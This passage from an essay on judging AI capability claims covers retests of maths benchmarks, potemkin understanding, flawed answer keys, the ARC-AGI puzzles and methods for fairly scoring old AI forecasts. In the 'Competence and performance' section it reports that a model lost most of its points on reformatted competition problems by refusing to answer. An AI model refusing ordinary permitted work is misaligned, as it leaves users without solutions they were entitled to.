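Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the problems with changed names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. One reason is that there were few original problems. A model that gets 80 of 100 right has a margin of error of up to eight points either way, so a drop of three or four may be due to chance. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder, and allowing for this removed half of the remaining significant results. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats tested. Another critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, had already recommended more careful statistics. However, a result that isn't significant doesn't show that there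 was no drop, and Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant remarks.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their maths problems containing supposedly irrelevant remarks, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, used 945 similar ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Models' scores on these dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark really was irrelevant, and rejected all but 117 of the problems. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points.

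The post concludes that the models had reasonably taken ambiguous remarks into account. This is plausible for many items. One rejected remark said that three of a basketball player's baskets had later turned out to be two-pointers, which changes the score. But the kiwi problem isn't ambiguous in this way, because small kiwis still count towards the total. Filtering with a language model could also remove the remarks that mislead language models. A second model used as a checker would have kept 36 per cent of the problems instead of 12 per cent. With only 117 problems, a true drop of several points would be hard to detect.

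Other studies have used altered problems to test newer models, or have altered harder problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separated logical errors from arithmetic slips. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tried 13 changes to the presentation of problems from the AIME, an American school competition. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) gave AI agents scientific tasks with false premises or altered evidence.

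| Source | Alteration | Model | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* | Slightly changed GSM8K problems | GPT-4o | About 1 |
| *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* | AIME problems, presented differently | GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* | The same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 |
| *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* | Invalid premise | GPT-5.6 | 31 |
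| *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* | Altered data or statistics | Eight models | 34 to 53 |

The original complaint about names, numbers and stray remarks no longer applies to the best models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that irrelevant context made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. However, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists altered olympiad problems that still lower the scores of leading models. A list of examples can't show how common such cases are.

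The last two rows describe a more serious weakness. When the evidence was altered, the agents carried out the steps of the task almost as well as before but reached wrong results. GPT-3 did something similar when it gave a date for the Golden Gate Bridge being moved across Egypt, which never happened. A test can't detect this fault if all its questions make sense.

### Defining a word and using it

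Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for potemkins directly by asking seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to recognise examples of each concept, produce their own and edit texts to fit it. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

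Among concepts that the models had defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 55 per cent for recognising examples, 40 per cent for producing them and 40 per cent for editing them. The first figure is easy to misread because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing between two answers would count as 100 per cent. The models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical LessWrong post, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers and points out that people also show a gap between defining a concept and using it, though perhaps a smaller one.

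That objection matters more than the doubling, because the paper's argument depends on a contrast with people. By its definition, a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make mistakes on the same tasks.

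The definition of potemkin understanding also treats an interpretation as a fixed function, so a single wrong answer, even a slip, shows that a model has the wrong interpretation. A student who labels 99 sonnets correctly and misreads the hundredth would have potemkin understanding by this standard.

The critic rightly likes one of the paper's other measures. The researchers asked each model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't one, and later asked the same model whether the text was an example. This test needs no comparison with humans, because a model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once. After undoing the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model released less than a year later, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

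The models ranked quite differently on a second automatic test, in which they marked their own answers to questions they had written. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, the worst at recognising their own examples, had the lowest and third-lowest failure rates on this test, and o3-mini did worse than either. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, their rankings should be roughly the same.

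### Right answers that get no marks

Samuel Bowman helped create SNLI and then helped find its shortcuts. Three years later, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, he warned of the opposite mistake. He argued that researchers who wanted to counter hype often reported failures misleadingly, for example by citing an old model's mistakes as if they were limits of the field. He thought this would damage their credibility when they warned about real harms, and leave people unprepared for more capable systems. People made this kind of mistake in 2026 when they shared the GSM-Symbolic results as if they described current models, which prompted the LessWrong retest.

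A test can also understate ability when its answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems, and a program marks each repair by running tests on the code. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and published the results on 23 February 2026. According to Epoch AI and The Decoder, at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. If every correct repair to those 82 failed, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 per cent, so flawed tests may account for most of the gap between that score and 100 per cent.

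The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. This doesn't neatly cancel out the effect of the flawed tests, because a model that has memorised the accepted repair can pass a flawed test, while one that works out a correct repair by itself may fail. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

Epoch AI also found faults in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, and in June 2026 published a new version that corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems. An error in a problem does not always make the official answer wrong, but where it did, a model that solved the problem correctly lost the mark. The respondents who forecast 40 per cent for 2025 therefore predicted almost exactly the score reported on a faulty test.

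Wrong answer keys also hide progress near the top of the scale. Suppose one item in ten has a wrong key, and a capable model never happens to match a wrong key. If the model solves a share *a* of all problems, it scores 0.9*a*. A model that solves 95 per cent scores 85.5 per cent. If its successor makes half as many real mistakes, it scores 87.75 per cent, and readers may conclude that progress is slowing down.

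### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows English. Test scores measure performance, and test conditions can hide competence.

A low score sometimes has a trivial cause. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the standard software for running GSM8K cut off some models before they had finished their working, so they raised the limit from 256 tokens to 1,000. Without that change, a model that wrote out long working would have looked bad at arithmetic. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 points when the AIME problems were presented differently, far more than GPT-5.4 did, but most of the loss came from refusals to answer. A refusal is no more use than a wrong answer to a user who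 needs the solution, but it doesn't show that the model reasons badly.

BERT failed on HANS even though earlier tests of grammar had shown that it could distinguish subjects from objects. When the premise was "The judge called the lawyer", it always accepted "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to BERT's training examples for the inference task, in which relying on shared words rarely gave the wrong answer. After they added 30,000 sentence pairs in the style of HANS, about 8 per cent of the original training set's size, BERT did very well.

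It is hard to say whether the extra training brought out an ability BERT already had or taught it a new one. Some of the improvement carried over to comparisons between animals, which HANS does not include. But BERT still scored zero on one type of passive sentence when the added examples did not include that type. The less help a model needs, the better the evidence that it already had the ability. Success after raising a token limit, which teaches the model nothing, is therefore better evidence than success after training on 30,000 examples, which can teach it a great deal.

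A model's defender can blame a failure on the prompt, and a sceptic can attribute any success to a shortcut. Both should name the supposed cause and test the explanation by removing it. If the model succeeds when the prompt is changed, the defender was probably right. If it no longer succeeds on paired items that rule out the shortcut, the sceptic was probably right.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to build a test on which memorised skills would be of little use. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program can become excellent at chess this way and be unable to do anything else. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much practice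 it gets and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes a later summary in which he calls intelligence "a process" and skill its output.

His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one published puzzle, green lines run across a black background. In the "after" grids, the lines are the same but some black cells have turned yellow. The rule is to fill in every area that the green cells enclose. Green cells that touch only at their corners count as connected, but a line with a gap encloses nothing.

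Solving this puzzle takes some idea of inside and outside, which young children have, but it does not require language or school knowledge. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising this one does not help with the next.

| Date | Test | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | ARC-AGI-1 (GPT-4o) | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 (preview of o3) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
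| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's memory features (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.9% |

When o3 succeeded on the first version, Chollet wrote in the announcement by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, that the result was a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He also wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and that he expected it to score below 30 per cent on the next version. By his criterion, general AI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

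He and his colleagues concluded in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that progress had required more than scaling up the deep learning of the time. Ben made a similar claim about the short-story exam. Like o1, o3 had extra training by trial and error, so its success doesn't refute a claim about what larger models alone can do. It does count against the view that a language model could not be the core of a system that solves such puzzles.

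Accuracy doesn't measure efficiency, which is the main concern of Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar scores differed in cost by a factor of more than 1,000. The third version therefore includes efficiency in the score. It uses small video games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the controls. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six preview games, each with eight to ten levels, and every level introduces something new. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI system beats the test when it needs no more moves than people do, averaged over games it has never seen, so finishing every level in twice as many moves is not enough.

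### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on 3 September 2026. They differ by 37 points because of the harness, the software that controls the model's input and memory. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other used features OpenAI designed for managing the record of a long game.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was general AI. Finding out which company has the best model requires testing under equal conditions. The score from the better harness is more useful for judging what a customer can do with Astra.

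The choice is harder for a sceptic's claim about ability. If the standard harness makes the model lose track of its earlier moves, 62.7 per cent understates how well it can work out a new game. But if the added features contain the designers' ideas about how to explore a game, the designers deserve part of the credit for the 99.9 per cent. Testing the same features with other companies' models would help. If every model improved by a similar amount, the standard harness was probably limiting all of them. Even the lower score is a rise from 0.5 per cent in under six months.

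### Moved goalposts or planned measurement?

Sceptics move the goalposts when they change what an earlier claim meant after it has failed, and releasing a new test doesn't by itself do that. Critics may see moving goalposts in the three versions of Chollet's test, because each appeared while AI was mastering or about to master the last. But Chollet conceded the result on the first version and announced what he expected from the second before anyone had taken it.

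The timing also supports him, at least for the third version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published in January, reports six months of work on it and says it will be released early that year. The best entry in the 2025 competition had scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), so the designers started well before any system beat their second test. But the same paper describes the second version as a response to systems that had beaten the first by using more computing power.

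The critics have a better argument about how ARC Prize designs its tests. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low opening score is guaranteed, as it was on Marcus's lists of mistakes. The scores of 3.0 per cent in May 2025 and 0.5 per cent in March 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how far AI was behind people in general, and the speed of the later rise is more informative. It took about five years for a system to score above 75 per cent on the first version, but only 14 months for the best score on the second to rise from 3.0 to 92.5 per cent.

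It is also unclear what passing the tests would prove. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that they may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle, and that Chollet's definition doesn't specify whether doing well on tasks set by somebody else is enough for general intelligence. The video games partly answer the first objection, because they have little in common with the coloured grids. The second objection still stands, so ARC Prize can decide after each success that something is still missing. Chollet's criterion about inventing tasks would limit this only if he said in advance how long the search for such tasks may go on and how many people must find them easy.

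### Evidence that adds up

Each kind of check rules out a different explanation for a high score, so a second check of the same kind may add very little. Suppose a model has passed the short-story exam, and a reader thinks it equally likely that the model has the ability, has memorised the questions or is using a shortcut. Assume that a model with the ability passes any version of the exam 90 per cent of the time. A model that has memorised the questions passes new or altered versions only 10 per cent of the time. A model using a shortcut passes new stories by the same writers 90 per cent of the time, because those writers leave the same clues, but passes altered pairs only 10 per cent of the time.

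| Explanation | At first | After it passes new stories | After it also passes altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 33% | 47% | 89% |
| Memorised questions | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| Shortcut | 33% | 47% | 10% |

If the examiners had used a second set of new stories instead of altered pairs, the reader would have ended up assigning a probability of about 50 per cent to ability and 50 per cent to a shortcut. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why GSM1k, though a good test, can't distinguish ability from a shortcut the way HANS was designed to.

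The model may still have learned a trick that works for any short exam question, altered or not. The natural way to check is to give it a different kind of task, such as advising an actor who is playing one of the characters, or continuing the story from the point of view of someone who doesn't know what the reader knows. If it does well, any trick it is using would have to be general enough to begin to resemble the ability being tested.

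Consistency matters because a model that misunderstands a story may still answer most questions about it correctly. If an examiner asks the same question in several ways, as in the proposed retest of Marcus's items, the answers should agree. A model can also be consistently wrong, so this check is useful only alongside the others.

Carla, who set scores aside, might still be unconvinced. To persuade her, researchers would have to look inside the program, as they did with the Othello model. They could look for a representation of what each character believes, change it, and see whether the program's answers change to match. If the answers did change, Carla would have to argue that a program can work out what the characters believe, and use this to answer questions about them, without understanding the story.

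## How to score an old prediction fairly

People who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether an old prediction failed, because the prediction was loosely worded or had no deadline. The table lists eleven sceptical or cautious predictions, then three optimistic ones for comparison.

| Claim | Kind | Made; due | Resolution criterion | Outcome | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
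| Bar-Hillel: no program will choose the right "pen" | Undated forecast | 1960; none | The sentence with its story | Two translation programs chose an enclosure in 2024 | One sentence may be luck |
| Winograd designers: passing takes common sense | Forecast tied to a verdict | 2012; none | Near-human score | 90% in 2019 | Whether the programs had any |
| Karpathy: computers are "very, very far" from getting the joke | Undated forecast, method claim | 2012; none | None | Models explained similar jokes in 2023 | Meaning of "far" |
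| Surveyed researchers: even chance of a good history essay | Dated forecast | 2016; 2026 | High grades, no plagiarism | Probably met early | Who marks, and how often it must succeed |
| Bender and Koller: a pure language model can't add three and five | Method claim | 2020; none | Correct small sums | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers in 2020 | Whether sums test meaning |
| Marcus and Davis: more data won't make "trustworthy intelligence" | Method claim | 2020; none | None | Later models avoid the published mistakes | Meaning of "trustworthy"; changed training |
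| Hypermind contestants: 12.7% on MATH | Dated forecast | 2021; June 2022 | Best published score | 50.3% | Result came on the last day |
| LeCun: text can't teach that objects move with a table | Method claim | 2022; none | Correct answer | GPT-4 probably gave it | No error rates |
| Vitor: no generator will draw three of five scenes | Dated forecast | 2022; June 2025 | One correct picture in ten | All five drawn | Generous terms |
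| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold | Dated forecast | 2022; 2025 | Gold-medal level | Reached in July 2025 | One result, partly luck |
| Marcus: no robust solution to hallucinations | Dated forecast | 2024; end of 2024 | None for "robust" | Held | Meaning of "robust" |
| Simon: a computer will be chess champion | Dated forecast | 1957; 1967 | Beating the champion | 1997 | How to count lateness |
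| Hinton: deep learning will beat radiologists | Dated forecast | 2016; 2021 | None | Hospitals still need radiologists | Whether he meant only reading scans |
| Suleyman: false statements "largely eliminated" | Dated forecast | 2023; 2025 | None for "largely" | Still a problem | Meaning of "largely" |

### Wrong about when, or wrong about what

Eight of the 14 claims had a deadline, including all three optimistic ones. When a dated forecast fails, the forecaster may have been wrong only about the timing. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a LessWrong post, gives the hypothetical example of somebody in 1960 who predicted an unlikely event for 2010. If the event happens in 2011, that person is technically wrong, but much less wrong than somebody who predicted one for 1965 that has never happened.

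One way to express the difference is to divide the time something took by the time the forecaster expected. A ratio above 1 means the forecaster was too optimistic, and a ratio below 1 means too pessimistic. Simon allowed ten years for a chess champion and it took 40, so his ratio is 4. Hinton allowed five years and ten have passed, so his is at least 2. Researchers expected the history essay to take 9.6 years, and if ChatGPT could write it in November 2022, their ratio is about 0.7. Hypermind's contestants expected a score of 52 per cent on MATH after almost four years, and it took less than two, so their ratio is below 0.5.

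The ratio can't be used for the six undated claims, all of which are sceptical. Those that failed were usually wrong about what a method could do. Bender and Koller were wrong about sums, Karpathy about data and LeCun about tables because they misjudged what a program could learn from text and pictures. Their claims would still have been wrong with a later deadline.

### Missing dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50 per cent chance. He had to use judgement for some phrases, such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline.

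The predicted dates for human-level AI tended to fall a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts, and 21 of these put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 other predictions. They saw the same pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. If people say "20 years" in 1970 and again in 2010, the date contains very little information about AI.

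Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups.

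Armstrong accepted the correction and sorted the predictions again. AI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 27 per cent of their predictions, compared with 54 per cent for people working specifically on artificial general intelligence and 47 per cent for futurists. He called the data "incredibly sparse", so these differences are only suggestive. Grace could find the error only because the two researchers had published their data.

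### Vague words

In 2020 volunteers used a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false) to rate 105 predictions that Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had made in 1999 about 2019. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* shows that the number of predictions counted as true depends on how one combines the ratings. Three predictions had an average below 1.5, six had a median of 1, and 14 had 1 as their most common rating. For a prediction about cochlear implants, the most common rating was 1 but the average was about 2.5, because many raters chose 4 or 5. The raters apparently disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

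The gap can be much wider when a forecaster's admirers score the predictions. Kurzweil's admirers credited him with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", or off by a year or two. Counting those 12 as correct adds only eight points, yet when Luu checked the list cited for this claim in *Futurist predictions*, he got 7 per cent. He found most of the predictions of two other futurists, John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, too vague to score.

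Armstrong and Sotala recommend restating a vague claim as something that people can check, without making it stronger or weaker to suit one side. Their own example shows how hard this is. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala turn this into the prediction that self-reference "will be an issue" for advanced AI. This is easier to check, but Lucas would probably not recognise it as his claim, and it could come true even if machines did everything he thought impossible. The author of a claim should be able to accept the restatement as his or her view and admit a mistake if it proves false. Writing the opposite claim beside it, as Habryka did with Marcus's predictions, helps to reveal wording that almost nothing could contradict.

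### Which predictions people remember

A hypothetical group of sceptics makes 100 claims, of which 90 turn out right and ten wrong. Wrong claims make better stories, so people retell eight of them but only nine of the right ones. A newcomer hears 17 claims, nearly half of them wrong. The table has the same bias. Most of its eleven claims by sceptics are there only because people still argue about them, so they can't show how often sceptics are wrong.

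Remembering only successes is just as misleading. Harvard Business Review's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020) describes Jerker Denrell's study of forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events (six) had the worst overall accuracy, with an average error of 41.5 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. Somebody who often makes extreme forecasts will get some surprising ones right, so a sceptic or optimist with one famous success may still have a poor record.

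Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this problem by choosing forecasters who were famous for something else. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he asked the firm Arb Research to score only the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Contractors helped mark the predictions correct, incorrect or ambiguous. When a prediction had no date, Arb generally gave it the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

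The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go by). The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5, and both percentages exclude ambiguous cases.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct overall | Correct when difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
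| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

A score depends a good deal on how one counts ambiguous predictions. Asimov's overall figure falls to 35 per cent if they all count as wrong and rises to 56 per cent if they all count as right. The percentages for difficult predictions are also based on few cases. Heinlein's, for instance, comes from one success in 17 predictions.

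Karnofsky calls the three records together "mediocre" but not hopeless, and admits that he has no clear standard for what would be good. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post about an earlier round of ratings, notes that such predictions are not yes-or-no questions, so even 30 per cent correct can be well above chance. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Few random guesses about telephones would have been that accurate. Other correct predictions are less impressive, such as Heinlein's that there would be no time travel.

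### Hindsight

Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. They later asked the students to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. In another experiment, Fischhoff described a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told different groups of readers different outcomes. Each group tended to think the outcome it was given had been the likely one, even when he asked readers to answer as if they didn't know it.

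Someone who judges a 2016 forecast today knows that chatbots can write essays, so the researchers' caution looks more foolish than it did at the time. Arb's difficulty ratings have the same weakness, because the scorers had to guess decades later what had once seemed obvious. Documents from the time are a better guide. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that even 52 per cent on MATH by 2025 seemed surprisingly high, so he can't have thought the low forecasts were obviously wrong.

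### Changed methods and wrong reasons

A method claim, like the one made by the invented critic Ben, is tested only if developers keep to the named method. GPT-3's correct sums therefore count against Bender and Koller's claim, but the success of o1 or of systems that use tools leaves Marcus and Davis's claim about more data untested. A sceptic whose claim is untested gets no credit for having been right.

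A correct forecast can also rest on bad reasoning. Econlib's *Unconditional prediction is overrated* compares admiring people for correctly predicting a recession to admiring them for correctly guessing a coin toss, and gives more credit to those who were right for the right reason. Hofstadter was right that programs would pass the Winograd test but less accurate about how. Bar-Hillel was right that high-quality translation was a long way off but wrong about where the necessary facts would come from. A judge should mark the outcome and the reason separately, and consider only reasons the forecaster wrote down beforehand, because it is easy to find a good reason after the event.

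### A procedure

1. Fix the sample before checking any outcomes. It could be every prediction in one author's essays, or a random selection from a journal. A commenter on *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asked for this, wanting a database of exact wordings or at least a large random sample.
2. Restate each claim with a test and a deadline that its author would accept, and keep the original words beside it. Somebody who doesn't know the outcome should do this if possible.
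3. Give the restated claims to several judges who don't know who made them. If a judge recognises a claim, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether it would be as convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.
4. Allow "cannot be resolved" as a final mark and report how many claims receive it. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, it was slightly more than 10 per cent.
5. Score a simple baseline on the same claims, such as the rule that nothing will change.
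6. Mix in optimistic claims from the same period, score them by the same rules and publish all the data.

Blind judging will often fail for famous claims, because anyone who knows the field will recognise examples such as the box in the pen. It works better for a large sample of mostly forgotten claims. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, took the last step with five well-known cases. They applied the same tools to Kurzweil's predictions as to two famous criticisms of AI, Hubert Dreyfus's critique and Searle's Chinese Room.

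### Karpathy's "very, very far"

A fair sample from Karpathy's post would include every statement about the future of AI, not just the one in its title. The restated test could be to explain the joke in most of a set of new photographs like the one of Obama and the scale. Nobody has run that test, but suppose the models of 2023 would have passed it. Karpathy would then have been just about right if "very, very far" meant more than ten years, but wrong if it meant more than 20.

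Arb's way of filling in a date doesn't help, because Karpathy's post contains no dated predictions to average. Another way is to use what counted as far in 2012, but nothing in the post shows that Karpathy meant the same thing. The predictions in the collection that Armstrong and Sotala published that year most often put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away. If "very, very far" meant at least 15 years, Karpathy expected no success before 2027 and was too pessimistic. Choosing that reading now, when it makes him wrong, would be hindsight.

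Judges should therefore mark the phrase "cannot be resolved". They can still mark his method claims, and would probably fail the one about images, text and a clever learning algorithm. Comparing the phrase with the baseline prediction that "nothing will change" doesn't help, because that prediction also needs a deadline. An optimist who says only "soon", as Marc Benioff did about his "digital labor revolution", should get the same mark.

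### A 2.3 per cent chance of Olympiad gold

The superforecasters' forecast includes a date and a number. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that this was exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI says, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, that its model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet.

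Even in this case, the score depends on the criterion. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021) concerns the same competition, but neither winning system was open source, so their success doesn't settle that question. The Forecasting Research Institute counts gold-level performance as enough, so by its standard the event happened.

The superforecasters gave gold a 2.3 per cent chance, so their Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The tournament's AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent and score 0.84. A baseline that assumed no change would have given gold no chance and scored 1, so the superforecasters only just beat it on this measure, though its log score would have been infinite.

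Two forecasts from before the tournament make a better comparison. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts his own chance of gold in at least one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's at 16 per cent. The 2022 Olympiad was over by the end of that October. If the chance was the same every year, their figures amount to about 6 and 12 per cent for the remaining three. The result was between two and a half and five times as probable on their forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

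Christiano worked out in advance how much the result should count. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, which would double his weight relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit. A commenter objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it was unreasonable as advice to readers.

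Luck also played a part, as people had pointed out before the event. Christiano expected that at least one of the four Olympiads would probably have an easy set of problems. A commenter who had been on the jury of a similar competition noted that a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 problems without coming close to solving the hardest one. In 2025 both systems scored 35 and missed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. But they wrote proofs in ordinary language, so anyone who had expected a specialised equation solver to win gold would have been right about the medal but wrong about the kind of system that won it.

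Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* adds that a model already on sale could solve one medium-difficulty problem when allowed four attempts, and came fairly close on two easier ones. The medal was therefore a smaller advance on the models of early 2025 than it seemed. A mistaken forecast from 2022 is still wrong, because the question was whether systems would reach gold by 2025, however gradually.

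A 2.3 per cent forecast gives machines about a 1 in 43 chance of winning gold, which is a poor forecast but not a claim that they could never win. An optimist who gave a 97.7 per cent chance to something that then didn't happen would get the same Brier score. Simon, Hinton and Suleyman gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can only be marked right or wrong.
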